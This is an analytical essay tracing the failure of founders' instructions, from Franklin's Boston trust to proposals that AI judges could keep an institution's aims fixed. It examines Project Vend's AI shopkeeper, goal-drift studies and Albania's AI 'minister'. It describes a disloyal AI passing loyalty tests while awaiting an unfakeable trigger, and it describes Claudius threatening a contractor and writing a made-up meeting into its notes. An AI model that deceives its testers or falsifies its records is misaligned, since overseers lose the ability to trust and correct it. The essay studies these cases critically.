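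Each town was to lend the money at 5 percent a year to married craftsmen under 25 who had completed an apprenticeship there. A borrower could have between £15 and £60, needed two respectable citizens to guarantee the debt, and had to repay a tenth of it every year. The managers would lend the repayments and interest to new borrowers. At 5 percent, money grows in a hundred years by a factor of

1.05¹⁰⁰ ≈ 131.5

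so £1,000 would become about £131,000. The town would then spend £100,000 on public works and lend out the remaining £31,000 for another century. Franklin rounded the factor to 131 and forecast £31,000 × 131 = £4,061,000 at the end. The town would receive £1,061,000 of this and the state £3 million, to spend as they liked.

This forecast assumed that every pound would always be out on loan, that every borrower would repay, and that citizens would run the scheme without pay. Franklin admitted that he might be indulging a "vain fancy".

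The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *The Franklin Foundation vs. Attorney General & others* (1960) recounts the history of Boston's fund, and *Franklin Fund is established*, from When and Where in Boston, gives the fund's final value. The table converts Franklin's pounds into dollars at the rate Boston received in 1791, $4,444 for £1,000.

| | Franklin's forecast | Boston's fund |
|---|---|---|
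| Balance after 100 years | $582,000 | About $391,000 |
| Paid out for public works | $444,000 | $329,000, in 1894 |
| Balance after 200 years | $18 million | Almost $5 million |

The hundred-year balance is calculated from the payout, which was 100/131 of the fund plus interest. Boston's fund earned about 4.6 percent a year in its first century instead of 5, which left it a third short of the forecast sum. In the second century it earned about 4 percent a year.

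Philadelphia's fund held only about $2 million in 1990. Franklin had given Boston and Philadelphia the same sum and almost identical instructions, so the difference between their funds came from the people who carried out those instructions and the opportunities they had.

### A shortage of apprentices

At first Boston had nearly all the money out on loan, as Franklin intended, but the number of qualified applicants was already falling by 1811. Loans made up less than 6 percent of the fund by 1836 and less than 1 percent by 1866, and the managers made their last loan in 1886. The court blamed the difficulty of finding guarantors, changes in the economy and the decline of formal apprenticeship. As factories replaced workshops, fewer young men finished an apprenticeship and opened their own shops, and those who did could not always find two citizens to guarantee their loans.

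Even the managers Franklin named did not last. He entrusted the Boston money to the town's selectmen and the ministers of its oldest Episcopalian, Congregational and Presbyterian churches. Aldermen replaced the selectmen when Boston became a city in 1822. In the twentieth century, the court appointed most of the managers.

Boston's fund survived because its managers invested whatever they could not lend. From 1827 they kept most of the money with an insurance company, and after 1931 they bought a range of securities. They could therefore follow Franklin's plan for compound interest in almost any economy, but the loans were meant for a kind of young man who had nearly disappeared. Philadelphia departed further from Franklin's will and in the twentieth century lent much of its fund as home mortgages.

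In 1958 the Massachusetts legislature agreed to end the Boston trust early and give the money to the technical school that the first payout had built. The law needed the court's approval, which the court refused in 1960. The school's managers had argued that the loans were the trust's whole purpose and that nobody could make them any more. The judges answered that Franklin had also wanted to give large sums to the people of 1891 and 1991, which was still possible. Their reading is reasonable, though it turned a fund for helping young craftsmen into savings for the city and the state. *Reliving the 200-year Saga of Benjamin Franklin's Massachusetts Trust* (Rounds, 2012) is by a lawyer who took part in the final dispute over the money, which politicians and judges settled only in 1993.

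### Two limits on the dead

English judges resisted permanent control of property by the dead as early as the fourteenth century, and a French law of 1560 stopped founders from binding more than two generations of heirs. In English and American law, this resistance led to the rule against perpetuities. In its classic form, a gift to a future owner is valid only if it is certain from the start to take effect or fail no later than 21 years after the death of somebody alive at the time of the gift.

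If a shipowner leaves his house to the first of his grandchildren to reach 21, the gift is valid, because his children are already alive when he dies and any grandchild who reaches 21 will do so within 21 years of a parent's death. A gift to the first of his descendants to captain a ship is void, because three hundred years might pass before any of them does.

The rule does not stop money from accumulating in the meantime. Peter Thellusson, a London merchant who died in 1797, left most of his fortune to grow untouched until every son, grandson and great-grandson living at his death had died. The courts upheld his will, and an alarmed Parliament passed an act in 1800 that generally limited such accumulation to 21 years.

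Charities are largely exempt from the rule against perpetuities, which is why Franklin could plan two centuries ahead. A family waqf would have broken the rule, since it passed benefits to descendants indefinitely. Several American states have abolished the rule for private trusts or greatly extended the time it allows, so a rich founder there can bind his family for centuries.

Under the cy-près doctrine (Old French for "as near as possible"), a court may redirect a charitable gift whose purpose has become impossible, impractical or illegal. The judge looks for a similar purpose, but traditionally asks first whether the donor had a general wish to do good or cared only about the exact scheme he described. Nonprofit Issues' *Bishop lacks standing to challenge cy pres ruling* describes a Massachusetts trust that paid for boys from two Catholic parishes to study forestry at either of two colleges.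 Its trustee asked the courts to let more people benefit, and the state's attorney general agreed. The waqf's rule also redirected income when a purpose failed, but it sent the money to the poor whether the founder had wanted to help sick travellers or support the teaching of law.

Courts are wary of using cy-près when the only reason is that the money could do more good elsewhere. Beryl Buck, a Californian widow who died in 1975, left oil shares to help the needy and support other good causes in Marin County, one of the richest counties in the United States. The shares turned out to be worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and the foundation in charge asked to spend some of the money in poorer places nearby. In 1986 a court refused, because it was still possible to spend the money in Marin. The managers of the Boston school had avoided cy-près for a different reason. Other charities could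 have put in a claim if the court had looked for the nearest purpose to Franklin's.

### Franklin against his own instructions

Both doctrines assume that a dead founder cannot be asked what he would want now. Guessing is hard because living founders revise their plans. In July 1788 Franklin left £2,000 in his will to make the Schuylkill River navigable. Eleven months later he cancelled the gift because he had heard that the work was unlikely to start for many years, and he created the loan funds instead, which he expected to be more useful. It is hard to believe that he would have kept their terms unchanged in 1836, when 94 percent of the money in Boston's fund was not on loan to young craftsmen.

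A fixed text therefore preserves its author's conclusions about the world he knew, but not the judgement that led him to them and would have led him to different ones in other circumstances. Resetting an AI to its founding state might preserve that judgement too, but this would help only if the AI's instructions left it free to use it.

Franklin's plan worked best where he left the choice to others. He suggested spending the first payout on bridges, baths and pavements, but let the managers decide what would be most useful. They chose a school, with matching money from the industrialist Andrew Carnegie. In October 1958, when the loan fund had not helped a craftsman for 72 years, the school had 1,085 day and evening students learning technical trades.

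## The proposal to keep an AI leader the same by copying it

Franklin could leave Boston his instructions but not the judgement behind them. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think AI would remove this limit. They point out that the Bible contains too little for anyone to work out what its writers would have thought about a new technology, but people could ask a stored mind directly. They build their design for a very long-lived institution around such minds.

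### Storing the aims

The founders would begin by training an AI to understand what they want. They could spend a long time discussing unusual cases with it. If they wanted their country to stay democratic, for example, they could decide with it whether a majority may vote to abolish voting. They could also give it a large archive about themselves, from which it could later predict their views on things they had never discussed. They could choose almost any aim, such as a ban on weapons of mass destruction or lasting reverence for one religion.

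The founders would then have to keep the AI's weights intact. Computers occasionally corrupt a bit, one of the 0s and 1s in which they store everything, but an institution can use spare copies to repair the damage. Suppose that over some period there is a 1 percent chance that a given bit flips in any one copy. With three copies, the institution can compare them and go with the majority, so it gets the bit wrong only if at least two copies have flipped:

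3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

That is about 1 chance in 3,400. With five copies it is about 1 in 100,000, and each further pair of copies makes it roughly thirty times smaller. Engineers can protect calculations in the same way, by running each step on several machines and keeping the most common result.

The calculation holds only if the copies fail independently. A fire in a computer centre destroys every copy in the building, so the institution would keep copies far apart and replace any that it lost. Only a worldwide disaster or a deliberate attack could then destroy them all. Finnveden and his co-authors consider this part of their argument solid, with good reason. But few founders have had their instructions lost. Francis's Testament, Hurrem's deed and Franklin's will all survived word for word.

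### Asking the original

The institution would use the stored AI as a judge. When an unclear case came up, officials would start a copy in its original state, tell it what it needed to know and ask for a ruling. The copy would have had no experiences since its training, so it would have had no chance to drift. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill compares this to conjuring the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton, two framers of the American constitution, and asking them what it means instead of the Supreme Court.

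The judge still has to learn about the present before it can rule, and whoever briefs it can influence the ruling. Finnveden and his co-authors would therefore start many copies and brief each one differently. Suppose Marta Veld had left such a judge to her Harbour Council, and a shipping firm offered to lease the docks for 99 years. Her charter forbids a sale, and the council wants to know whether a lease that long counts as one. It starts nine copies of the judge. Three read first about the wages the firm promises, three about a port that never got its docks back after a similar lease, and three read the contract first. The copies can then question one another and suggest what further copies should hear. If all nine refuse the lease, the council has a clear answer, but if their verdicts depend on what they read first, the briefing decided the case and the council should not trust the result.

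An AI that runs a harbour or a ministry has to remember its work from one day to the next. For jobs that need little memory, the institution would often reset the AI to a previously tested state. An AI engineer may need to work on one problem for months, so copies that had spent less time on it would have to approve each new design. Where an AI might go wrong at random, many AIs with slightly different backgrounds would decide separately, and the majority decision would stand.

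Voting among copies has the same weakness as keeping every copy in one building, because a single cause can make them all fail at once. A vote makes an error very unlikely if each copy has its own separate 1 percent chance of going wrong, but if one persuasive argument misleads all of them, a thousand copies will vote for the same mistake.

The proposal also has to settle who interprets the aims. If each AI kept its own understanding of them, AIs in different places might come to understand them differently and clash. The proposal leans towards a few central judges whose readings all the other AIs try to follow, asking when they are unsure. The Franciscans had a roughly similar arrangement after 1230, but with the pope as judge instead of copies of Francis. There would be several judges because a single one could fail and take the whole institution with it, and they would settle their disagreements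 before anyone acted on a ruling.

Before trusting an AI with a job, the institution would test its loyalty in simulated emergencies. A disloyal AI might behave well in every test and wait for a situation the testers could not fake, such as receiving the solution to a puzzle nobody had yet solved. The institution would therefore supervise the AI closely whenever something unprecedented happened and search its internal computations for signs of such a plan. According to the proposal, an institution willing to pay for it could probably develop AI transparent enough for this.

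If an argument keeps turning loyal judges against the founding aims, the institution could, as a last resort, choose some safe option, even a poor one, and train a simple AI to recognise the argument and keep it away from the other AIs. A very cautious institution could halt philosophy, or even all technological change. The proposal describes these measures as feasible but doesn't recommend them. Caplan's point that a closed state falls behind its rivals would not apply to an institution without rivals, which would lose only the progress it gave up.

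In MacAskill's own version, a dominant power trains an AI to enforce a written constitution. It then either lets that AI govern or builds every military and police AI to obey the constitution and refer disputes to that AI. Officials periodically reload the original AI to check on the ones that have been learning. A single country could do this within its borders. Two countries could bind themselves to a treaty in the same way, if each could verify that the other's military AIs were loyal to the treaty.

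### What the design takes for granted

The founders would need to align the AI, which means getting it to pursue the aims they intended, so that any harm it does the institution is accidental, not sabotage. Nobody can yet do this reliably. Finnveden and his co-authors say that people currently know less about predicting and controlling advanced AI than about predicting and controlling other people. But they think the founders would face an easier version of the problem than most AI developers do. The AI would only have to be human-level, and a dominant institution could forbid rival AIs, so it could use methods too slow and expensive for a company with competitors. The AI would not have to match the founders' values exactly either, because they might prefer one slightly imperfect handover to a permanent AI leader over a long series of imperfect handovers between human generations.

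That is the simplest case against succession, but copying one leader indefinitely puts all the risk on a single choice. Khomeini decided within four years that he had named the wrong heir, and he could still dismiss him. If founders gave an AI the power to defend itself and then noticed a fault in it, they might not be able to take that power back, and because the AI would not die, no one else would get the chance later.

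The authors also assume that the institution dominates the world. They claim that an AI-run institution could pursue its aims faithfully until somebody outside stopped it. Separately, they claim that an institution with uncontested military and economic power could prevent anyone from stopping it, because it could build loyal AIs for every essential job and, if necessary, assign one to watch each person. They think it would mainly have to control access to very destructive weapons and prevent unauthorised departures into space. They are least sure about the danger of hacking.

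The proposal's supporters are less confident about preventing drift than about storage. Error correction catches a computer that processes information wrongly, but an AI's values might also shift while the computer works perfectly, because the AI has learned something. If the AI kept its goals in a separate file, engineers would need to do little more than protect that file. But human values seem to be spread across many habits and intuitions, and an AI's may be too. Supporters think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate drift from within, but they have no argument that covers every possible source of it.

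They also warn that resetting a mind, and some of the tests, would be seriously wrong if the mind were human and may be wrong for an AI. They leave that question open, partly because they want to know what an unscrupulous founder could do.

### The old causes, one at a time

Copying would affect the causes of past succession crises very unevenly.

| What went wrong | Where it happened | With an exact copy in charge |
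|---|---|---|
| Nobody knew when the ruler would die | Nobles and generals who began to plan as a ruler aged | Removed |
| There was no heir, or none that people accepted | England after the *White Ship*; Spain in 1700 | Removed |
| The heir was dangerous | China's deposed crown princes; Garner Ted Armstrong | Removed, though whoever controls the weights could still replace the leader |
| The heir had aims of his own | Henry VIII's children; Joseph Tkach | Removed at the top |
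| Nobody could ask what the founder had meant | The friars after 1226; the judges who read Franklin's will | Mostly removed |
| Somebody else gained the power to interpret | Gregory IX; the owners of Ben & Jerry's | Not removed |

Copying would work best against the problems in the top half of the table, which all arise because people expect the leader to die. Some of these problems could return if a replacement is planned. An institution may come under pressure to adopt a better model, and its officials would then start planning for the replacement instead of a death.

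Successors with their own aims are a harder problem. If Henry VIII had never died, none of his children could have altered his church. But Stalin's colleagues wanted some of the changes they made after his death while he was still alive, and a ruler has to rely on his officials to carry out his orders even when they are reluctant. The design deals with this by making the officials AIs too. Copies of a human ruler might still turn on one another, because each would want power and comfort for itself.

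A copy of Francis could have ruled even on matters he never had to consider, such as bank accounts. The answer would have come from new reasoning rather than memory, but that reasoning would have been about as good as Francis's own, which is more than Gregory could offer.

Yet Gregory said he knew what Francis had intended, and he overruled him anyway. In a short version of his essay, Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, MacAskill adds to his comparison with Madison and Hamilton the condition that the ghosts' views would be decisive. Much depends on that condition, because the stored mind supplies only an opinion. Ben Cohen is still alive to object, but that has given him no power over Magnum. The authority has to come from somewhere else, in this design from AI police and soldiers who obey the judge.

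Some of the breaks in the historical cases had little to do with succession. Governments took the waqfs' land because they needed money, and Boston ran out of apprentices. A rival can also conquer a state whose leader never dies.

### Which day's founder?

An exact copy preserves the leader as of one date, but founders change their minds. A copy of Henry VIII from 1521 would have defended the pope, but by 1534 Henry had broken with Rome. A copy of Herbert Armstrong from 1939 would have told members that nobody could give orders to a local congregation, a principle that would have ruled out most of the church he later built.

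MacAskill's example has the same difficulty. In 1791 Madison argued in Congress that the constitution did not allow a national bank, which Hamilton had proposed and defended. In 1816, as president, Madison signed a law creating a second national bank. So the ghost of the younger Madison would have disagreed with both Hamilton's ghost and President Madison.

The founders could choose a date and accept the result. But the stored judge will have to learn about later events, and Finnveden and his co-authors ask how anyone could tell whether a judge that changes its ruling has drifted or responded sensibly to new facts. One of their tests is to give a less-informed copy a short, accurate summary of what the better-informed copy now wants. If the less-informed copy is sure that doing this would break a rule it never wanted broken, the institution should suspect drift.

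The result of this test depends on how much the summary includes. If the Lenin of 1918, who had banned private trade, were told only that the Lenin of 1921 was letting peasants sell their grain and private shops reopen, he would probably call it a betrayal. If the summary also covered the failed harvests, the peasant revolts and the Kronstadt rebellion, he might well agree with his later self. But a summary that included everything would turn the less-informed judge into a well-informed one. Used strictly, the test would have prevented a retreat that probably saved the regime. The paper acknowledges that its methods would block changes that come from reflection as well as the changes nobody wants.

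An institution could avoid the trap by occasionally replacing the stored original with a wiser, later version. Each replacement would be a small succession, and somebody would have to decide when to make it and which version to promote. The paper suggests that it may be good to keep an institution stable against everything except a few sources of change that its founders approve, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. Copying would then preserve the procedure for changing the institution's aims, while the aims themselves could change.

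### How long would it last?

Some invented numbers give a sense of how much copying could add. Suppose an institution changes its leader every 20 years, and each change has a 30 percent chance of ending its founding aims. Suppose too that everything else, such as conquest, revolt, bankruptcy and a leader's change of mind, ends them at a rate of 1 percent a year. Spreading the 30 percent evenly over each 20 years gives the total yearly risk *r*:

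*r* = −ln(0.7)/20 + 0.01 ≈ 0.0178 + 0.01 = 0.0278

If the risk *r* stays constant, the chance that the aims survive for *t* years is e^(−*rt*). They last 1/*r* years on average, or about 36 years here. If breaks happened only on the day of a handover, in years 20, 40 and so on, the average would be about 42 years.

| | Yearly risk | Average life of the aims | Chance of lasting 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
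| Handovers and other causes | 2.78% | 36 years | 6% |
| Handovers alone | 1.78% | 56 years | 17% |
| Other causes alone | 1% | 100 years | 37% |
| Needed for a 90% chance of lasting 1,000 years | about 0.01% | about 9,500 years | 99% |

An undying leader who never changed would nearly triple the average time an institution's aims last, from 36 years to 100. But with a risk of 1 percent a year from other causes, the aims would have only about 1 chance in 22,000 of lasting a thousand years. To raise that chance to 90 percent, the institution would have to cut the risk to about 0.01 percent a year.

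The same numbers also explain why people who want permanence dislike handovers. A thousand years would contain fifty of them. Even if nothing else could go wrong, each could have no more than a 0.2 percent chance of a break for the chance of getting through all fifty to be about 90 percent.

The risk need not be constant, however. Finnveden and his co-authors note that an institution could first make itself stable for a few decades and use that time to become more stable. Suppose the risk is 1 percent in the first year and then falls by a twentieth every year. The yearly risks add up to about 20 percent, and the aims have about an 82 percent chance of never being lost. The institution would have to keep getting safer for centuries, which no dynasty, party or order in the historical record did. Europe's primogeniture kingdoms came closest, but many of them still disappeared into unions.

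The figure of 1 percent a year has some support from real regimes. *Quantifying the 'end of history' through a Bayesian Markov-chain approach* (2022) simulated 100,000 countries that started as full autocracies and moved up and down a scale of democracy at rates estimated from past changes. Half had become democracies after about 69 years, which corresponds to a constant risk of about 1 percent a year. The fit is loose, because a constant 1 percent risk would leave nearly 6 percent of the countries still undemocratic after 287 years, compared with fewer than 1 percent in the simulation.

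That figure includes democratisation from every cause, not only handovers, so a total of 2.78 percent may look too pessimistic. But the simulation did not count cases where one autocracy replaced another or a ruling party dropped its programme, and either would be a break here. In the same model, full democracies had a median life of 244 years, even though they change leaders far more often than autocracies do, so a regime can have frequent successions and still last a long time.

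### Sandberg's ageless dictators

Sandberg estimated something narrower, how long rulers would stay in power if they did not age. He described the estimate in an interview with Wiblin and Harris (2018), *Oxford's Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war*. Using databases of political leaders, he fitted a Cox model, the method Kokkonen and Sundell used for kings, to see how age changes an authoritarian leader's risk of losing power. With the effect of age removed, the average dictator's rule lengthened from about 12 years to about 16. In 2023 Finnveden and his co-authors still described the published results as forthcoming, so the figure rests on what Sandberg said in the interview.

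Sandberg explains that relatively few dictators die at home in bed. A new dictator is at high risk because he is surrounded by enemies. The risk falls as he gets rid of them, stays low for a while, and then slowly rises, partly because he ages. Most dictators are brought down by the men closest to them.

If ending ageing would extend a ruler's time in power from 12 years to 16, then at a constant risk, ageing accounts for a quarter of the danger to the ruler's position. In the invented example, handovers accounted for nearly two-thirds of the danger to the founding aims. Both figures could be right, because a new leader may abandon the aims whether the last one died of old age or was overthrown in a coup, and ending ageing would prevent only the first kind of handover.

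Averages also obscure the most secure rulers, who matter most here. Caplan had told the same podcast that if Stalin's attempts to extend his life had succeeded, there was an 80 percent chance that he would still be ruling Russia. Over the 65 years from 1953 to 2018, that implies a risk of about 0.3 percent a year. A ruler with Sandberg's average of 16 years would have had less than a 2 percent chance of lasting that long. Stalin was safer than average, since he had killed his rivals long before 1953 and was in the low-risk part of Sandberg's curve. Caplan's number still looks far too high, given how frightened Stalin's closest colleagues were by then. But if dictators did not age, even a few who were that secure would be a serious problem.

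Old age may also matter more now than it did for most of the rulers in such databases. The political scientist Jacob Nyrup reports that the average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while democratic leaders have stayed at around 55. Eleven of the world's 55 dictators were 69 or older in 2016, according to *When Dictators Die* (2016). Nyrup tests whether better medicine or a lower risk of removal explains the rise. If dictators have become harder to remove, more will die in office, and four years would be too low an estimate for today's rulers.

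Sandberg was also thinking of human rulers with human guards, whereas a loyal AI guard would not grow impatient to take power. If a leader gains about four extra years from not ageing, most of the stability in Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's design must come from replacing the people around the leader with AIs.

### The critics

MacAskill's opponents often argue from history, in which nearly everything has changed sooner or later. He replies that a roulette ball also moves unpredictably until it settles in a slot. This comparison proves little by itself, because nobody knows whether societies can settle in a similar way. His better argument is that specific causes of change, such as death and imperfect inheritance of values, could disappear. That is plausible for several of the causes in the historical cases, but for outside force it depends on whether the regime dominates its rivals.

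The economist Robin Hanson criticized the version of the argument in MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*. Hanson thinks immortality alone is far from enough to give a ruler stable values or control of the world. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, he adds that even a power that dominated the Earth for a very long time would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years, so its dominance would not last forever. Finnveden and his co-authors accept the exception for aliens. It matters to philosophers who consider trillions of years, but hardly at all to people living under such an institution.

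Hanson's doubt about control of the world is more serious. He thought the only route in the book that came close to it was a single AI that improved itself explosively. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman do not need such an AI, because they imagine most of the world's powers agreeing to set up the institution, but they admit that getting this agreement looks like a bigger obstacle than the cost. Governments have rarely agreed to give up control of their armies. Hanson also notes that MacAskill, who fears lock-in, wants a central power strong enough to stop one set of values from crowding out the others. Founders with worse intentions could use such a power to lock in their own values.

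In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Holden Karnofsky takes up Hanson's criticism because his own essays had relied on lock-in, which he admits they treated thinly. He thinks technology could remove most of the things that have upset rulers' plans, including death, after which "a lot changes in the handoff". He expects competition between societies to be the hardest source of change to remove, since an enemy would have the new technology too. He suggests that whoever first automates science might get so far ahead that nobody could compete, that the great powers might divide up space by treaty, or that settlements in space might be easier to defend than to attack. The first possibility requires much more than a human-level AI leader, and the others are guesses about conditions nobody has seen.

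A reader of MacAskill's summary asked what would happen if several undying institutions with conflicting values fought one another, and suggested that natural selection would decide among them. Karnofsky similarly thinks that if military competition never ended, the most aggressive and hardest-working beings might come to fill most of the galaxy. That outcome would be predictable and might last for a very long time, but it wouldn't be what any of the institutions was founded to achieve.

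Karnofsky and Finnveden's group also argue that lock-in becomes likely given enough time, because an open society could close in any year and a closed one never reopens. This holds only if closed societies last. Suppose an open society has a 0.1 percent chance of closing each year. If closed societies break down at 1 percent a year, the rate in the example without handovers, then in the long run the world is closed only about 9 percent of the time. If they break down at 0.01 percent a year, it is closed about 91 percent of the time.

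## AI systems already put in charge: Anthropic's shop and Albania's minister

Nobody has built the institution that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe. But in 2025 an AI company let a language model run a small shop, and the prime minister of Albania presented another AI system as a minister. Neither post carries much power. The copying argument depends on an AI in charge staying the same from day to day and remaining in charge, and the two cases give some early evidence on both points.

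### A shop in an office lunchroom

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, set up the shop in its San Francisco office with Andon Labs, a firm that tests AI systems for safety. The shop had a small refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for payments. A model called Claude Sonnet 3.7, which the staff nicknamed Claudius, managed it. Willison quotes part of the model's instructions in *Project Vend*. Under them, Claudius owned the business, had to earn a profit by selling popular products, and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

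Claudius could search the web, choose the stock, set the prices and talk to customers on the office messaging system. It had to email Andon Labs for any physical work, such as restocking the fridge. Andon Labs employees also played the wholesaler without telling Claudius. Claudius was told in its instructions that it was the owner, but Anthropic and Andon Labs could change its job or its tools whenever they liked.

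The shop lost money. Claudius bought metal cubes, which had become popular after one employee jokingly asked for one, and sold them for less than it had paid. It passed up an offer of $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online. For a time it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. Customers also talked it into handing out discount codes. When an employee pointed out that nearly all the customers were staff, so a staff discount made little sense, Claudius agreed and announced that it would abolish the codes, but it was offering them again within days.

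Anthropic suggests that Claudius relapsed because Claude had been trained as a helpful assistant, which made it too willing to grant requests. Claudius had been told to put profit first and had announced a sensible policy, but the habit in its weights was stronger. If that is right, the fault was there from the start, although the relapse looks like value drift. Every exact copy would have had the same fault, so founders who store an AI's weights would also store habits they never chose.

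### The day Claudius took itself for a person

On the afternoon of 31 March 2025, Claudius referred to a conversation about restocking with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee named Sarah. When a real Andon Labs employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. Overnight it claimed to have signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's address in *The Simpsons*. The next morning it promised to deliver orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When Anthropic employees objected that a language model cannot wear clothes, it tried to send a string of emails to the company's security team.

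Claudius found an explanation for its behaviour in the date, 1 April. Its notes soon described a meeting at which the security team said somebody had altered it, as an April Fool's joke, to believe it was a person. The meeting never took place. Claudius repeated the story to the staff and went back to running the shop. Anthropic does not know what set off the episode or how Claudius recovered, and it warns against drawing large conclusions from one example.

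By then the false story was in the shop's notes. Any later session that read them would have seen the invented meeting alongside the real cash balances, and would have had no memory of its own to check either against.

### Same weights, different notes

A language model's weights normally stay fixed while it works. It can take account of recent events only through the text in front of it, and the amount of text it can handle at once, its context window, is limited. The shop's full history was too long, so Claudius had a tool for saving notes and reading them later. Leaving aside a little randomness, its next action depended on four things:

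weights + standing instructions + notes + new messages → next action

Suppose the shop's operators start two copies with identical weights and instructions but different notes. One copy can read in its notes that the shop has ended discount codes because nearly all its customers are staff. The other's notes list only prices and the cash balance. If a customer asks each copy for 25 percent off, only the first has a reason to refuse, so they may well give different answers despite having the same weights.

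Each new session is therefore a small succession. The new session takes over the post with the old one's papers but without its experience. An AI manager that starts afresh every morning goes through 365 such handovers a year, more than the papacy has had in nearly two thousand years. If each has 1 chance in 200 of losing or garbling a note on which the institution's purpose depends, the chance that the note is still intact after a year is

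0.995³⁶⁵ ≈ 0.16

Operators can make this much safer by putting the founding instructions, word for word, at the start of every session, so the AI doesn't rely on its notes for them. It still needs the notes for what it has worked out about applying the instructions, and a reset would erase the good notes along with the bad.

Poor notes cannot explain every breakdown, though. *Vending-Bench* (2025), an earlier paper by Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs, tested models on a simulated vending business. Some long runs went badly wrong there too, but the failures had no clear connection to when a model's context window filled up.

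### Measuring goal drift

Drift is hard to measure in a shop where staff are trying to fool the manager. Rauno Arike, Elizabeth Donoway and colleagues tried to measure it under controlled conditions in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025). They gave models a goal in the standing instructions for a simulated stock-trading job, then pressured them to pursue a competing goal. The best performer, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with extra support built around it, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens (about 75,000 English words) in the hardest setting, but every model they tested drifted to some degree. As the record of past work grew, the models became more likely to continue whatever pattern they found in it, and drift increased with this tendency.

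*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), by Achyutha Menon and colleagues, used the same simulated trading job to test newer models, which mostly kept to their goals even under pressure. But when the researchers started them with the record of a weaker model that had drifted from its goal, many drifted too. Of the models tested, only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently.

This matters more for an institution than the first result, because an AI leader's sessions would inherit records all the time. It also gives founders a reason to distrust an earlier, weaker system's files even when its replacement is much better. Neither study comes close to the timescale founders care about. The 75,000 words are about the length of a novel, and the head of a ministry might have to take in more than that in a week.

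### New models and an AI chief executive

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase, in which Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5 replaced the first model. Anthropic rewrote Claudius's instructions and gave it a customer database, a display of what it had paid for its stock and a way to collect payment before ordering. A human still had to approve every purchase. The shop opened branches in New York and London, and it rarely had a losing week anymore.

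The models, tools and instructions all changed over the same months, so the improvement cannot be credited to any one of them. Anthropic counts stricter procedures among the changes that helped most. Claudius now had to research prices and delivery times before answering a request, instead of quoting a low price immediately. The company concluded that bureaucracy matters because checklists preserve what an organisation has learned. Every new session gets the same written procedure, whereas Claudius's resolution to stop giving discounts had lasted only days.

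Customers kept calling the manager Claudius, though three different models had held the job. The name had come to refer to the office, as "the king of England" does.

Anthropic also gave Claudius an AI chief executive called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and had to approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80 percent and the number of items given away by half. But Cash approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, both of which cost the shop the full price of an item. Anthropic suspects that the business made money despite Cash. On some nights the two AIs exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning.

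Cash and Claudius ran on the same model, which Anthropic thinks is why they shared so many blind spots. When an engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, both were ready to sign until an employee told them that a 1958 American law bans trading in onion futures. Finnveden and his co-authors want AIs to check one another's decisions, but in the shop the checker added little because it made the same mistakes. They also propose briefing each copy differently as a precaution, which nobody in the shop tried.

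The shop also had a disputed succession. While the staff were voting on a name for the chief executive, one employee claimed that his whole part of the company had voted for "Big Dawg", a name suggested by a colleague called Mihir, and then proposed changing it to "Big Mihir". He offered no evidence for the votes. Claudius mistook this for an election to the post and announced that Mihir was now chief executive. In 1989, Iran's Assembly of Experts also relied on a claim it could not check, when Rafsanjani reported what Khomeini had said in private. The Assembly had nobody above it to correct a mistake, whereas the people running Project Vend took control back and gave the job to Cash.

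Andon Labs has since put AI agents in charge of a café and a shop of its own. Fortune (2026) reports that the café's lead agent advertised for a barista, interviewed applicants by telephone and made job offers without human help. At the San Francisco shop, an agent called Luna hired two full-time workers, but Andon Labs is their legal employer and would remain so if it replaced Luna.

### A minister by decree

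Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot that helped people find services on e-Albania, the government's online portal. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama presented it as a minister who would rid public procurement of corruption. Albania has to make progress on corruption to join the European Union, and Rama has promised membership by 2030. Ta Nea's *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό* (2026) reports Rama's argument that technology has a great advantage in a country where family ties are so widespread, because it has no friends and does not fear reprisals.

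The legal basis for Diella, Albania's virtual minister of artificial intelligence, was thin. The president issued one decree on 12 September 2025 to appoint Rama prime minister and another on 15 September to appoint his cabinet. Both made Rama responsible for setting up and running Diella, but neither appointed Diella to any office.

Opposition members protested when the government showed parliament a video of Diella giving a speech, and the session ended after 25 minutes without the usual debate. Thirty-nine members of the opposition Democratic Party then asked the Constitutional Court to strike out the passages about Diella. They argued that the president had invented a ministry and given the prime minister duties that are not in the constitution. Anila Bisha, the actress whose face and voice Diella uses, sued for one million euros. She had agreed to portray an assistant on the portal,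 not a minister. A court in Tirana refused to order Diella's immediate suspension but allowed Bisha's case to continue.

On 8 October 2026 the Constitutional Court rejected the opposition's request. ATV's *Propao pokušaj razrješenja albanske AI ministarke* points out that the judges found only that they could not review the decrees on the grounds the opposition had chosen, not that the appointment was constitutional. In their full reasons, published on 9 November, they nonetheless described Diella as a platform without legal personality that cannot act independently, according to Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026). Officials remain responsible for anything they do with AI, and institutions must be able to suspend a system if somebody may have tampered with its data.

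Two judges dissented, according to *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”* (2026). They thought that a minister has to be a human being who can bear political and legal responsibility, and that calling software a minister was more than a question of image. The majority and the dissenters thus agreed that Diella is not a minister in law, but disagreed about whether the court should do anything about the title.

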